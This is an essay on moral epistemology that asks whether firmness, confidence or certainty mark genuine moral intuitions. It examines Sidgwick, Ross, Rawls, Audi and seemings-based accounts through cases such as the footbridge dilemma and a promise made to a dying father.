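# Firmness and Confidence as Marks of Genuine Moral Intuition

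## What moral intuitions are, and what it means to hold one firmly or confidently

Philosophers use the term *moral intuition* for verdicts such as the judgment that it is wrong to push a man to his death in Judith Jarvis Thomson's footbridge case. A trolley is heading toward five people tied to a track, and a large man stands on a footbridge above it. Pushing him off would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley and save the five. People who find this wrong usually do so straight away, without deriving the answer from a principle.

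Philosophers give such verdicts considerable weight. Act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if it maximises well-being, seems to recommend the push, and many philosophers count the verdict as evidence against the theory. Ethical intuitionists go further and hold that people can know some moral truths without arguing for them. Their school runs from Samuel Clarke in early eighteenth-century Britain to W. D. Ross in the twentieth century, and has since revived. Some intuitionists add that a genuine moral intuition is firm, and many philosophers outside the school trust a confident moral judgment more than a hesitant one.

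Suppose a woman judges that the push is wrong and says she holds this view firmly. She might mean that she has made up her mind, that she feels sure, that she would say the same next year, or that she thinks the push would be monstrous. These are different facts about her, and it is far from obvious that any of them bears on whether she is right.

### Intuitions, seemings and self-evident propositions

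A moral intuition is a moral judgment or appearance that does not rest on inference from other beliefs. Someone who condemns the push only because a trusted priest condemns all killing shares the belief of the woman on the bridge, but it is not an intuition because they inferred it. In everyday speech, "intuition" also covers expert hunches, such as an experienced nurse's sense that an infant has sepsis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* sets these hunches aside, as philosophers generally do.

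The phrase "judgment or appearance" obscures a dispute about what intuitions are. Some philosophers think an intuition is a kind of belief; David Lewis called intuitions "simply opinions". Others think it is a seeming, a state in which something appears true to a person, whether or not the person believes it. They usually compare it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines still looks longer to a viewer who has measured both.

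Self-evidence is a property of propositions, not of mental states. A proposition is self-evident if it is true and adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it. Ross thought it self-evident that we have a duty to keep promises. He would not have called the footbridge verdict self-evident, because the case sets a duty not to harm against a duty to help, and he left such conflicts to judgment. So a verdict can be an intuition without being self-evident.

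A self-evident proposition need not be obvious, as Bedke points out in *Intuitionism in Ethics*. It follows from the meanings of the words that one man can be both father and grandfather of the same child, yet most people need a moment to see it. Bedke also borrows an example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath to show that an obvious proposition may not be self-evident. Ordinary people find it obvious that encouraging children to smoke is wrong, but someone who knew nothing about tobacco could understand that sentence perfectly and have no justification for believing it. How sure people are of a proposition is therefore a poor guide to whether it is self-evident.

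### Six things that are easy to confuse

Each row of the table gives a way to find out one thing about the woman who says that the push is wrong.

| Term | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Firmness | Ask whether she has made up her mind or is only leaning that way |
| Subjective confidence | Ask how sure she is that her answer is right |
| Strength of the seeming | Ask how forcefully the push strikes her as wrong, whatever she believes |
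| Stability | Put the same case to her again next month, or after a different case |
| Severity | Ask how wrong the push would be |
| Moral conviction | Ask whether she sees the matter as one of fundamental right and wrong |

**Firmness** means having settled on an answer and holding to it, rather than merely leaning towards it. The term is used in this debate because the intuitionist Robert Audi requires an intuition to be "a moderately firm cognition". Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, takes this to mean at least that the person has settled on an answer.

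Silva argues in *On Believing and Being Convinced* that a person can be extremely confident of something without believing it or being convinced of it, so making up one's mind is not just a matter of reaching some level of confidence, say 90 per cent. On Silva's account, how convinced someone is depends roughly on how strongly they are disposed to rely on the proposition. Suppose a member of a hospital ethics committee has read half the file and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the proposed treatment is wrong, but is keeping the question open until she has read the rest. Her colleague is firmer but less confident. He has read everything and decided against the treatment, and he will vote and argue accordingly, though he admits that the case is hard and puts his chance of being right at 65 per cent.

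**Subjective confidence** is how sure a person feels or says they are that their answer is right. The two can differ, and people can be certain without feeling anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* notes that people remain certain that two and two make four even while they are thinking about something else. Partly for this reason, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti measured degrees of belief by bets. If someone regards 80 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if a statement is true, they believe the statement to degree 0.8. A bet on the footbridge verdict would be hard to settle, so researchers who study moral judgments mostly have to ask people how confident they are.

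How strongly something seems true to a person can differ from how confident they are that it is true. It strikes Stratton-Lake very strongly that there are twice as many natural numbers as even numbers, though he knows this is false. In his moral example, it seems to him that if an act is permissible, then it is at least somewhat wrong for others to try to prevent it. This principle still appeals to him, but he gives it no credence, because strikers are allowed to score goals and defenders do nothing wrong in trying to stop them. Similarly, a committed utilitarian may feel the wrongness of the push in the footbridge case as keenly as anyone while being confident that it is right. A person can also be confident of something that doesn't strongly seem true. Richard Price, an eighteenth-century intuitionist, allowed that an intuition can be faint and obscure, and a person might become very sure,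 through argument or testimony, of something that had only ever seemed faintly true.

**Stability** is giving the same answer when a question is asked again on another occasion or in a different order, whereas confidence is how sure a person is at a given moment. Someone may have no doubt on Monday that the push is wrong and, after a week with a utilitarian friend, have no doubt on Friday that it is right. Someone else may give the same answer every year for thirty years and never be more than fairly sure of it. *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman 2003) discusses a related notion from the philosopher Michael Smith, *robustness*, and explains it as the stability of a person's confidence in the light of new information. Robustness is more demanding than stability, since a person could keep the same answer while losing confidence in it.

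**Severity** is how wrong the person judges the act to be. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril, in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, give the clearest example: many people are as confident that it is wrong to lie to a friend for personal gain as that it is wrong to kill an innocent person, but think the killing much worse. Confidence can also vary where severity is hardly at issue. The philosopher Ridge is more certain that pain is bad than that white lies are permissible. Both confidence and severity matter in deciding what to do. Lenman, following Smith, observes that great confidence about a minor matter sometimes outweighs slight confidence about a grave one, and sometimes the reverse.

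Experiments can easily confuse how wrong people think an act is with how confident they are in that judgment. A participant who marks 7 on a seven-point scale of wrongness has reported severity, which doesn't show how confident the participant is. Cohen and colleagues remark that psychologists have usually asked people to accept or reject moral claims without asking how confident they are.

Cohen and colleagues asked people how confident they were in moral claims and tested whether the answers behave like probabilities. If a hot drink must be either tea or coffee, someone who is 70 per cent confident that it will be tea should be 30 per cent confident that it will be coffee. Desires don't work this way, since a person can badly want both. The researchers asked some participants how confident they were of a moral claim and others how confident they were of its opposite, so that nobody could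 make the two figures add up on purpose. In this respect, confidence in moral judgments resembled belief more than desire. The result doesn't show that anyone's moral confidence is accurate, but it does suggest that being "80 per cent sure" about the footbridge case is the same sort of report as being "80 per cent sure" that the drink will be tea.

**Moral conviction** is the sense that an attitude is a matter of fundamental right and wrong. Psychologists measure it by asking people about it directly. A typical question, from the review *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* by Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), is how far a person's feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". Silva's "being convinced" is a different state, since one can be convinced that it will rain. A person can also have moral conviction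 without certainty, or certainty without moral conviction. A woman who enjoys marijuana may have no doubt that she wants it legal but regard this as a matter of taste. Someone else may oppose capital punishment as fundamentally wrong and still be troubled by the thought that the other side could be correct.

In practice, firmness and confidence often occur together. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, describe people with a moral conviction about an issue as more confident that their position is correct. But Luttrell and Togans (2021) report that the more people see an attitude as moral, the more it resists change, even when researchers control statistically for how certain they are. Across 21 issues in three studies that Skitka and colleagues review, moral conviction also had a substantial correlation (0.50) with people's impression that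 their own position is an objective truth.

### Feeling certain and being entitled to certainty

None of the six describes the person's grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *psychological* certainty, which is an attitude, from *epistemic* certainty, which depends on the person's evidence and general position to know. A man can be psychologically certain that it is raining in Paris when he has no reason to think so and it isn't raining there. If a proposition is epistemically certain for him, he is entitled to be certain of it, whether or not he is. John Locke's rule that people should proportion their opinions to their evidence would be unnecessary if they did so automatically.

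Where the answers are known, we can check how well people's confidence matches their correctness. This check involves two separate abilities. Suppose Ruth and Tom answer the same ten factual questions, state how sure they are of each answer, and each get seven right.

Ruth answers ten questions and says she is 70 per cent confident in each answer. Seven are right, so her calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, is perfect. But because her confidence is the same for every answer, it doesn't help anyone identify the three wrong ones.

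Tom says "99 per cent" for the seven answers he got right and "90 per cent" for the three he got wrong. His calibration is very poor, because his average confidence is just over 96 per cent and he got only 70 per cent right. But a friend who knew his habits could keep the 99s, discard the 90s and have only correct answers left. Tom is more confident when he is right than when he is wrong. Psychologists call this ability discrimination, and Ruth has none.

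A philosopher who gives more weight to the more confident of two moral judgments is relying on something like Tom's ability, and Ruth's would not help. Testing for either ability requires knowing the correct answers. These are easy to look up for capital cities, but very hard to establish for moral cases like the footbridge.

### A defining condition or evidence of truth

The claim that genuine moral intuitions are firm can mean that firmness is a defining condition, which a state must meet to count as an intuition, or that firmness is evidence that the judgment is true. Audi treats it as a defining condition. On his account, as Garcia (2021) describes it in *Intuitions in 21st-Century Moral Philosophy*, an intuition must be non-inferential, firm, based on adequate understanding and independent of theory, and a judgment can meet all four requirements and still be false.

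The definition and the evidential claim need different support. To defend the definition, one looks at which cases the concept of an intuition covers and asks, for example, whether someone who is only inclined to think the push wrong has an intuition or something less. The definition could be right even if firm moral judgments were mistaken as often as tentative ones. Similarly, a prediction has to be about the future, but that doesn't make it more likely to come true. To defend the evidential claim, one has to give a reason to think firm judgments are right more often than tentative ones. That claim could hold even if tentative judgments were intuitions too.

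Even if intuitions are evidence in ethics and are firm by definition, it does not follow that their firmness is evidence. On Audi's account, an intuition must also rest on an adequate understanding of what it is about, and that understanding might supply all of the intuition's evidential weight.

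## How Sidgwick, Ross, Rawls and Audi use certainty and firmness

Besides defining an intuition or indicating that it is true, firmness can be used to select the judgments a moral theory should fit. A theorist may leave out judgments that people are unsure of without assuming that the rest are true, just as a pollster can drop the "don't knows" without thinking that the remaining respondents are right.

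### Sidgwick: certainty has to be earned

In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick sets four conditions that a proposition that looks self-evident must meet to deserve the "highest degree of certainty attainable". Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still look self-evident after careful reflection. It must be consistent with the other propositions the person accepts as self-evident. And it must not be denied by anyone the person has equal reason to trust. The premises of sound reasoning need to meet these conditions only approximately.

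Sidgwick does not include feeling certain among his tests for a genuine intuition, because too many other things produce the feeling. He warns that any strong sentiment tends to look like an intuition, and that people readily call desirable whatever they happen to desire. Repetition has a similar effect, and psychologists have since run experiments on familiarity. *Methods of Ethics* lists several things that people mistake for moral intuitions, including blind impulses, vague preferences, the results of rapid and half-conscious reasoning, and current opinions to which "familiarity has given an illusory air of self-evidence".

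Sidgwick observes that people usually know their society's etiquette and follow it without asking for reasons. They often see at a glance what is polite "just as clearly" as they see what is right. A Victorian dinner guest might have been as sure that one must not eat peas off a knife as that one must not steal the spoons. The guest would notice only on reflection that polite custom is the final authority for the rule about peas. Sidgwick adds that the moral codes of other countries and periods contain rules that look just as conventional to us, so we should suspect that ours does too.

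Sidgwick recommends reflecting more carefully on apparent intuitions, helped by discussion with other people and, to a lesser degree, by asking where the intuition came from. Reflection includes a test he takes from Descartes, asking oneself whether one clearly and distinctly apprehends the proposition to be true. The test uses a person's own sense of certainty only to rule out propositions as premises. A proposition that passes may still be false, since Sidgwick denies Descartes's claim that the test protects completely against error.

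Common-sense morality disappoints Sidgwick because he requires self-evident principles to be precise. Almost everyone agrees that people should keep their promises. But people hesitate or disagree about whether a promise still binds when circumstances have changed and keeping it would now harm the person who received it, or when that person has died. Each exception added to settle such cases makes the rule look less self-evident. People's certainty about the vague rule does not carry over to any precise one. When two rules conflict, someone can also be equally sure of both, even though at least one of them needs correcting.

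Sidgwick's condition about other people's denials bears on confidence. Truth is the same for everyone, so when two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If neither has more reason to suspect the other's mind than their own, Sidgwick thinks that comparing the two judgments makes each of them temporarily neutral. Each then alternates between affirming the proposition in one act of thought and being neutral about it in another. The proposition can therefore still seem true to someone who has become less confident of it.

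Agreement does not make a proposition certain, though. Someone who accepts it only because everyone else does has not seen for themselves that it is true. Sidgwick calls the absence of disagreement a "negative condition", meaning that it is necessary for certainty but not sufficient.

The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry on ethical intuitionism points out that Sidgwick's own principles fail the test. For example, many parents would reject his principle that each person must count anyone else's good as much as their own. Sidgwick replied that even someone who aims at the good of all should mostly look after a few people close by, so ordinary partiality may reflect practical good sense, and that only the dissent of equally reliable judges counts. He never found as neat an answer to the egoist, and he called the conflict between egoism and benevolence the profoundest problem in ethics.

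Sidgwick observes that reflective people do not find verdicts on particular cases "quite indubitable" either, and that someone who compares their conscience's verdicts at different times often has trouble reconciling them. People turn to general rules to settle such doubts, and Sidgwick says that intuitionists commonly attribute "ultimate certainty" to these rules.

### Ross: convictions as data

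W. D. Ross also reserved certainty for principles. Yet in *The Right and the Good* (1930), in a remark that Bedke quotes, he wrote that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move apartments but could do slightly more good by spending the day elsewhere. If the right act is always the one that does the most good, he should break his promise. Ross replies that ordinary people do not think this. When they keep a promise, they think it right because they promised. Ross rejects the theory because it conflicts with these convictions.

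Ross treats moral convictions as evidence, as scientists treat observations, but it is less clear that he treats their firmness as evidence. He selects convictions by who holds them, and he does not tell readers to keep the strongest. When convictions conflict, he keeps those that stand up better to reflection, as a scientist rejects an illusory perception in favour of a more accurate one. The main link to firmness is the word "conviction". A conviction is a type of belief, according to the earlier Stanford entry, and Stratton-Lake takes the word to mean a relatively firm one.

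Ross thought that how sure people can be depends on the question. He held that they could have only a probable opinion about how much conflicting duties weigh, so someone who is unshakeably certain that pushing a person off the footbridge is wrong claims more certainty than Ross's account allows.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* argues from experiments on sacrificial dilemmas that moral verdicts would make poor data if they shifted within a few days. Choosing people by their education also has a drawback, because well-educated people in one country have often been taught much the same things, and what they all find obvious may be what their teachers repeated.

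### Rawls: leaving out hesitant judgments

In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), John Rawls looks for principles that would account for the considered judgments of competent judges, and he explicitly requires that such a judgment feel certain to the person who makes it. The judge must also have looked carefully into the facts, must not stand to gain from the verdict, and must not have reached it by consciously applying ethical principles. The judgment must also be stable, by which Rawls means that competent judges at other times and places have reached the same verdict on similar cases, so his "stability" includes a good deal of consensus.

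In 1951, Rawls requires certainty because he thinks it more useful to study judgments that feel right to the people making them than judgments that seem confused or mistaken even to them. He distinguishes this feeling from logical certainty, which is a relation between a proposition and the evidence for it. He uses the feeling to select which judgments to study, and his case for doing so doesn't depend on showing that confident judges are right more often.

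*A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives a different reason. There Rawls sets aside judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence, or when they are upset or frightened or stand to gain, because he thinks such judgments are likely to be mistaken or to reflect too much attention to one's own interests. If hesitant judgments are worth discarding because they are more often wrong than the rest, confidence is at least a weak sign of being right, so the filter now rests on an evidential claim. Fear and self-interest can clearly distort a judgment, but hesitation is a more doubtful reason to discard one. A judge may hesitate because she is confused, but also because the case is hard or because she has noticed something that her more confident colleagues missed.

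A judgment that passes the filter can still be revised. Rawls treats the judgments that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust as fixed points, but only provisionally. In the process he calls reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts principles and judgments until they fit each other, which may mean revising a judgment that once felt certain.

Rawls is not an intuitionist in the sense used here, because he does not hold that people know some moral truths without argument. He uses the word "intuitionism" for the view that there are several basic moral principles and no rule for ranking them. He did, however, claim Sidgwick as a forerunner. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, describes a dispute over how Sidgwick justifies utilitarianism. Rawls reads him as justifying it by its fit with common-sense morality after due deliberation, so that common-sense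 convictions provide much of the justification. Peter Singer reads him as resting it on self-evident axioms, without which those convictions can't justify it.

A filter can let through the wrong judgments. *The independence of medical ethics* objects that a judgment may survive a first round of reflection without being any more enlightened, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to believe. It also cites Singer's suggestion that many moral intuitions come from parents and teachers who were religious believers, or who were themselves raised and taught by believers. Someone brought up this way may hold such intuitions without any hesitation.

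*Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* uses confidence more cautiously, to decide where an inquiry should begin. In its example, a person may suspect that their view of abortion comes from a religious education they have since repudiated, or that their feminist sympathies make them not sensitive enough to the status of the fetus. They can then start from related beliefs about killing in which they are more confident. But these grounds for suspicion concern where the belief came from, and they would be just as good if the person were entirely confident about abortion.

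### Audi: firmness as part of the definition

Firmness is only one of Audi's four requirements for an intuition, and an example makes them easier to understand. Hannah promised her dying father that she would never sell his violin. Nobody else heard the promise. She does not play, and a dealer has now offered her a good price, but she judges that it would be wrong to sell.

First, her belief must be non-inferential, meaning that she does not, at the time, hold it on the basis of a premise. If she had reasoned that broken promises weaken trust and that she must therefore keep hers, her belief would have the same content but would not be an intuition. She may still have thought about the matter for weeks. Dabbagh (2018), in *Intuiting Intuition*, explains that Audi distinguishes conclusions of inference from conclusions of reflection, and compares the latter to what someone sees in a painting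 or a facial expression after taking in the whole. Hannah might go over the illness, the promise and the money, and then simply see that she should not sell. Intuitionists need some non-inferential beliefs because, if every moral belief drew its justification from another, the chain of justification would never end.

Firmness requires more of her than leaning towards keeping the violin. Audi, as quoted by Dabbagh, says that a "mere inclination to believe is not an intuition". He holds that intuitions are typically beliefs, and sometimes knowledge, and someone who is only inclined to believe something does not yet believe it.

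Audi asks for a "moderately" firm cognition and sets no figure. He judges whether a belief is firm enough by what it would take for the person to abandon it. According to Stratton-Lake, it would take something weighty, such as a felt conflict with a firmly held theory or with another intuition. A friend's raised eyebrow should not be enough to change Hannah's mind. This test still allows a wide range of firmness. Settling on an answer is the minimum, but Stratton-Lake reads Audi as also accepting Ross's description of intuitions as convictions, which suggests something stronger. The committee member who decided against a treatment while putting his chance of being right at 65 per cent has certainly settled on an answer, but it is harder to say whether he has a conviction.

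The requirement of understanding means that Hannah must have a clear view of what she is judging. She has to know what a promise is, for instance, and see that her father could once have released her from this one and now cannot. This may take reflection, comparison with other cases, some inferences and a certain maturity. Stratton-Lake reads Audi as requiring that the understanding justify her belief, not merely cause it. Audi sees no reason to treat an intuition as even provisionally justified if the person who has it lacks an adequate understanding.

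Finally, the belief must be pre-theoretical, meaning that Hannah must not rely on a moral theory as evidence for it or put it forward as a hypothesis to explain other judgments. If she had taken it from Ross's list of duties, it could not serve as an independent check on Ross. In *The pre-theoreticality of moral intuitions*, Kulp says this seems the most problematic of the four requirements. Stratton-Lake would drop it, arguing that a belief based on a theory is inferred and so already fails the first requirement. Audi allows that a theory can still defeat a pre-theoretical belief.

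Hannah's belief could meet all four requirements and still be false, since none of them requires it to be true. Audi (2008), in *Intuition, inference, and rational disagreement in ethics*, notes that intuitionists do not regard judgments about single cases as self-evident. He likens intuitions to perceptual beliefs, which people are entitled to hold until something counts against them. If Hannah came to think that nobody can wrong a person who no longer exists, she would feel a conflict between the two beliefs and might sell the violin after all.

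However, Audi's account of how people give up an intuition is partly psychological, since a firmly held theory can displace one whether or not the theory is any good. He holds that the intuitions that deserve trust are those that "we can rationally hope will remain credible as we continue to reflect on them". Dabbagh rightly separates this from reliability, which means normally leading to the truth. A belief could seem credible for a lifetime and still be false.

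Dabbagh explains the firmness requirement by saying that an intuition must have some epistemic weight, "i.e. conviction". But epistemic weight depends on Hannah's grounds for her belief, not on the conviction with which she holds it. Audi says more carefully that an adequate understanding "tends both to produce cognitive firmness and to enhance evidential value". On this view, understanding promotes both, so making Hannah firmer in some other way would not strengthen her evidence. Her firmness could still be a sign that she has understood the matter, as long as other causes did not produce it just as often. Sidgwick's examples of strong sentiment and familiar opinion suggest that they may.

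Sidgwick's conditions are also harder for Hannah to meet than Audi's. People disagree about promises to the dead, so Sidgwick would deny that she has certainty unless she had some reason to think those who disagree are less reliable than she is. She can meet all of Audi's requirements without consulting anyone. If she found out about the disagreement, she would not necessarily have to change her view, because Audi allows that two people who appear to be equally good judges can rationally disagree.

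### From firm beliefs to seemings

Hannah's brother is a utilitarian. He thinks she should sell the violin and give the money to a hospital, although the sale seems wrong to him too. If moral intuitions are beliefs, he has no intuition that selling is wrong, because he does not believe it. Stratton-Lake thinks the belief account is mistaken about such people. He still has the intuition that 0.9 recurring does not equal 1, even though he has seen and accepted the proof that it does. It seemed to Ross that he had no duty to enjoy innocent pleasures when he could, yet Ross did not believe it. Error theorists, who hold that all moral claims are false, presumably still have moral intuitions. A defender of the belief account could say that all these people hold contradictory beliefs, but that would make them irrational in a much cruder way than they are.

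Stratton-Lake also objects that if Hannah's intuition is just her belief that selling would be wrong, it cannot justify that belief, since beliefs do not justify themselves, with a few exceptions such as the belief that one exists. This problem does not arise if the intuition is a seeming, because she then believes that selling would be wrong because it seems wrong, as she might believe that a wall is green because it looks green.

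Audi has moved some way in this direction. By 2008 he was distinguishing "doxastic" intuitions, which are beliefs, from intuitive seemings. Stratton-Lake reports that in a 2015 article Audi acknowledged that intuitions can persist without belief, and agreed that an intuition that is not a belief can justify one that is. In *The phenomenology of moral intuition* (2022), Audi concentrates on seemings and argues that intuitions often have a power like that of sense-perceptions to justify beliefs. He also distinguishes seemings from the moral judgments people base on them, arguing that the two differ in epistemic authority and in how they feel.

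The firmness requirement does not apply to seemings, since the sale seems wrong to Hannah's brother even though he has concluded that it isn't. Dabbagh describes seemings as gradable, involuntary and compelling, in the sense that people find it hard not to assent to what they present. But a seeming can be strong without being firm, as Stratton-Lake's intuition about 0.9 recurring shows. The requirement can apply only to intuitions that are beliefs, and it then has less to do with justification than before. If Hannah's belief rests on how the sale seems to her, the seeming supports the belief, and having made up her mind adds no support.

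The belief account still has an advantage when intuitions are used to test theories. A theorist who rejects a principle because it clashes with people's intuitions will want those intuitions to be judgments people would stand by. An appearance that a person dismisses as an illusion seems to be weak evidence against any theory, and requiring firmness excludes such appearances.

Dabbagh, who prefers seemings, takes three tests from the philosopher George Bealer for whether intuitions can serve as evidence: whether a person's intuitions are consistent with one another, whether other people's intuitions corroborate them, and whether observation or experience confirms them. The first two resemble Sidgwick's conditions about consistency and other people's denials. Neither list tests how strongly the proposition strikes anyone.

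## Whether firmness separates intuitions from prejudices and hunches

Anyone who tests moral theories against intuitions has to distinguish intuitions from hunches and prejudices. A hunch is a leaning towards an answer with little basis, as when someone expects a horse to win because of its name. A prejudice is usually settled, and sometimes fierce, but it comes from upbringing, fear or self-interest. Requiring intuitions to be firm seems a sensible way to exclude hunches, but it doesn't exclude prejudices, which people often hold more firmly than anything they have thought about. To exclude prejudices, Audi has to rely on his other requirements, mainly adequate understanding and independence from theory.

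### Intuitions without commitment

If firmness is necessary, nobody can have an intuition about a question without having settled on the answer. Huemer (2005), in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of *Ethical Intuitionism*, defines intuitions without this requirement. For him, a person has an intuition that something is so when it seems so to them from thinking about it, without inference from other beliefs. They need not believe it. His main example is a doctor who could save five patients by killing a healthy one and sharing out the organs. Philosophers who think the right act is always the one with the best consequences have to approve of the killing, but Huemer observes that even they admit it seems wrong.

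The same is true of a utilitarian who has decided that one should push the man off the footbridge. If intuitions have to be firm, he has no intuition that the push is wrong, and it is hard to say what he finds awkward about his own theory. *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition* describes a more everyday conflict. Kauppinen is fairly convinced by the arguments against giving money to street beggars, yet when he looks at a weather-worn face in the rain, it sometimes seems to him that he really ought to give this time.

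Huemer thinks intuitions are useful because they are independent of belief in this way. If they followed people's moral beliefs, they could not help anyone decide which of those beliefs are correct. For example, someone who came to accept utilitarianism would immediately lose every intuition that counted against it.

Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, takes the same view of intuitions in general. One of De Morgan's laws is that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "either not A or not B". When people first meet such a law, it often seems neither true nor false, but after a moment's thought it suddenly seems true. Bealer calls this event an intuition, and he holds that intuition and belief can each occur without the other. He believes many mathematical theorems because he has seen the proofs, though they seem neither true nor false to him.

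Commitment can also be missing because the seeming is weak. Suppose a woman hears for the first time about a trolley that she could divert from five people onto one. It seems to her, but only weakly, that diverting it would be permissible, and she leaves the question open. She has an intuition by Huemer's definition, which sets no minimum strength. Cecchini (2022), in *Are moral intuitions intellectual perceptions?*, does set a minimum, because people who guess do not find their own answers particularly convincing, whereas an intuition is at least somewhat compelling. But this minimum concerns how compelling the answer feels, so the utilitarian on the footbridge could easily meet it while being firmly committed to the opposite answer.

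Audi could reply that the woman has only a hunch, since she leans one way without having committed herself, and people have leanings about all sorts of things. That is a fair reply about her, but it doesn't fit the utilitarian, who has rejected the view that the push is wrong.

There is also reason to doubt that a hunch falls short of an intuition because it lacks firmness. Bealer imagines a creature whose guesses about extremely difficult mathematical truths are always right because, unknown to the creature, superior beings on another planet plant them by telepathy. Bealer denies that guessing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true would give the creature any reason to believe it. He uses the case to show that reliability is not enough to make something a basic source of evidence, but it also counts against firmness. Holding the guess firmly would give the creature no more reason to believe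 the theorem, because it would still have no sense, on considering the theorem, that the theorem is true.

A very faint seeming may still be hard to tell from a hunch. The philosopher Timothy Williamson denies that introspection reveals any feeling common to all intuitions. Kauppinen cites a response from Elijah Chudnoff, who compares an intuition to a melody. A melody consists of notes but is an experience of its own, and someone who listens for it as one extra note will miss it. Chudnoff may be right, but his comparison would not help the woman at the switch much in telling a faint seeming from a hunch. She could far more easily tell whether she had made up her mind, which is a practical point in favour of Audi's requirement.

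### Beliefs, attractions and inclinations

Philosophers who reject seemings offer several alternatives, most of which do not support the firmness requirement either. Ernest Sosa takes an intuition to be a felt attraction to assent to a proposition that arises from understanding it. Williamson says intuitions about imaginary cases are judgments or conscious inclinations to believe, which people reach with the ordinary ability to think about what would happen if things were different. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009) complain in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe* that he wavers between the two, and they choose inclinations.

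Earlenbaugh and Molyneux test whether a mental state requires belief. "I am glad that it is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds contradictory, so being glad of something requires believing it. "I hope that it is raining, but I don't believe that it is" makes sense, so hoping does not. By this test, judging something requires believing it but having an intuition does not, which is why they deny that intuitions are judgments. They add that a suspicion requires at least some confidence, since nobody can suspect that it is raining while certain that it isn't. If a hunch is like a suspicion, it requires more confidence than a seeming does, because the utilitarian could be certain that the push is right and still be struck by its wrongness.

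A person can be inclined or attracted towards an answer without having settled on it. Sosa, Williamson (when he favours inclinations), and Earlenbaugh and Molyneux therefore agree with Huemer, against Audi, that an intuition need not be firm, though they disagree with Huemer about what an intuition is. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux also deny that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence. On their account, philosophers are inclined to believe certain things and hope their readers share the inclination.

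People can be inclined to believe things for bad reasons. Stratton-Lake points out that someone may be inclined to believe something because it is flattering, in which case the inclination does nothing to justify the belief. If they are inclined to believe it because it seems true, the seeming justifies the belief, not the inclination. Cecchini gives a moral example, adapted from one about a scientist who cannot let go of a refuted theory. Clark's friends have convinced him that there are compelling reasons to think veganism permissible, but he is deeply attached to eating meat and still feels inclined to think veganism wrong, so he has an inclination without an intuition. Cecchini thinks one can explain this without seemings, because Clark is reacting to criticism of his diet and not to the breach of a moral norm.

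That leaves the view that intuitions are beliefs, which seems to make the utilitarian contradict himself. To avoid this, Cecchini suggests that fast, automatic thinking and slow, controlled thinking, which psychologists often distinguish, might each produce their own beliefs. The utilitarian would then have an automatic belief that the push is wrong and a reflective belief that it is right, much as a person may sincerely reject racism and still behave in a biased way. Cecchini also notes that an intuition tends to weaken slightly once reflection overrules it, whereas the lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion look just as unequal after they are measured. Stratton-Lake regards this as a difference of degree. He accepts that consequentialists might lose their contrary intuitions by avoiding everyone who shares them, and one of his graduate students says she has trained herself to stop seeing the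 illusion.

Dividing beliefs into two types may save the belief account, but not the firmness requirement. Audi requires a person to have reached a view on the matter, and the view the utilitarian has reached contradicts his automatic belief. A defender of the requirement has to say that only settled beliefs are intuitions, and that the utilitarian's automatic belief is something else that counts against his theory, as an intuition would. This is a coherent way to use the word, but it means that intuitions no longer include all the data of ethics.

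### Firm convictions that pass the other tests

Suppose a man raised in a segregated town thinks it plainly wrong for people of different races to marry. Nobody ever gave him an argument for this, and he has never looked for one. He would say so even to a hostile crowd. His belief is firm, he does not infer it from anything, and he has no moral theory for it to depend on.

Even if the upbringing of the man in the segregated town has tainted his belief, the belief can still be an intuition. *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics* distinguishes two things that philosophers could mean by calling intuitions pre-theoretical. The first is that people do not infer them from a theory, which the ban on inference already covers. The second is that exposure to theory has not affected them at all. This demand is too strong, since early religious teaching has shaped many people's intuitions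 and commitment to a theory gradually moulds those of others. If any such influence disqualified a belief, most other people would lose their intuitions too.

The requirement of understanding looks more promising, but the man seems to meet it. According to *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence* (Dabbagh, 2018), Audi thinks that understanding a proposition involves being able to tell which cases it applies to and to see some of what follows from it. The man can do both, since he knows which of his neighbours' marriages his rule condemns. Someone may object that if he understood the people he is judging, he would see that they are doing nothing wrong. That may be true. But if failing to see a moral truth is enough to prove that a person does not understand it, the requirement excludes this belief only because it is false, and we could not use it to find out which beliefs are false. Moral mistakes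 also do not generally look like failures of understanding. Bedke contrasts them with the mistake of denying that a vixen is female, and Stratton-Lake does not think that Sidgwick or G. E. Moore showed any lack of understanding when they denied certain principles of duty.

Audi has a better answer. He requires that a person form the belief in the light of their understanding, and the man absorbed his from the adults around him. If they had taken the opposite for granted, he would have understood the question just as well and answered it the other way, so Audi's requirement excludes him. However, most people's belief that they should keep promises also came from adults who took it for granted. An intuitionist has to say that their own understanding eventually took over from their upbringing, and the man will say the same of himself. Both hold their beliefs firmly, so firmness doesn't show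 which of them is right.

Bealer could say that the man has a belief but no intuition. Bealer holds that false appeals to authority and similar tactics can make a person believe almost anything, at least briefly, whereas intuitions are harder to change. Someone who merely repeats what he has heard may indeed have only a belief. But Bealer admits that philosophers disagree about how malleable intuitions are, and Cecchini thinks they vary a great deal with habits and social norms. Twenty years in a segregated town might well change both how a marriage strikes a person and what he believes about it.

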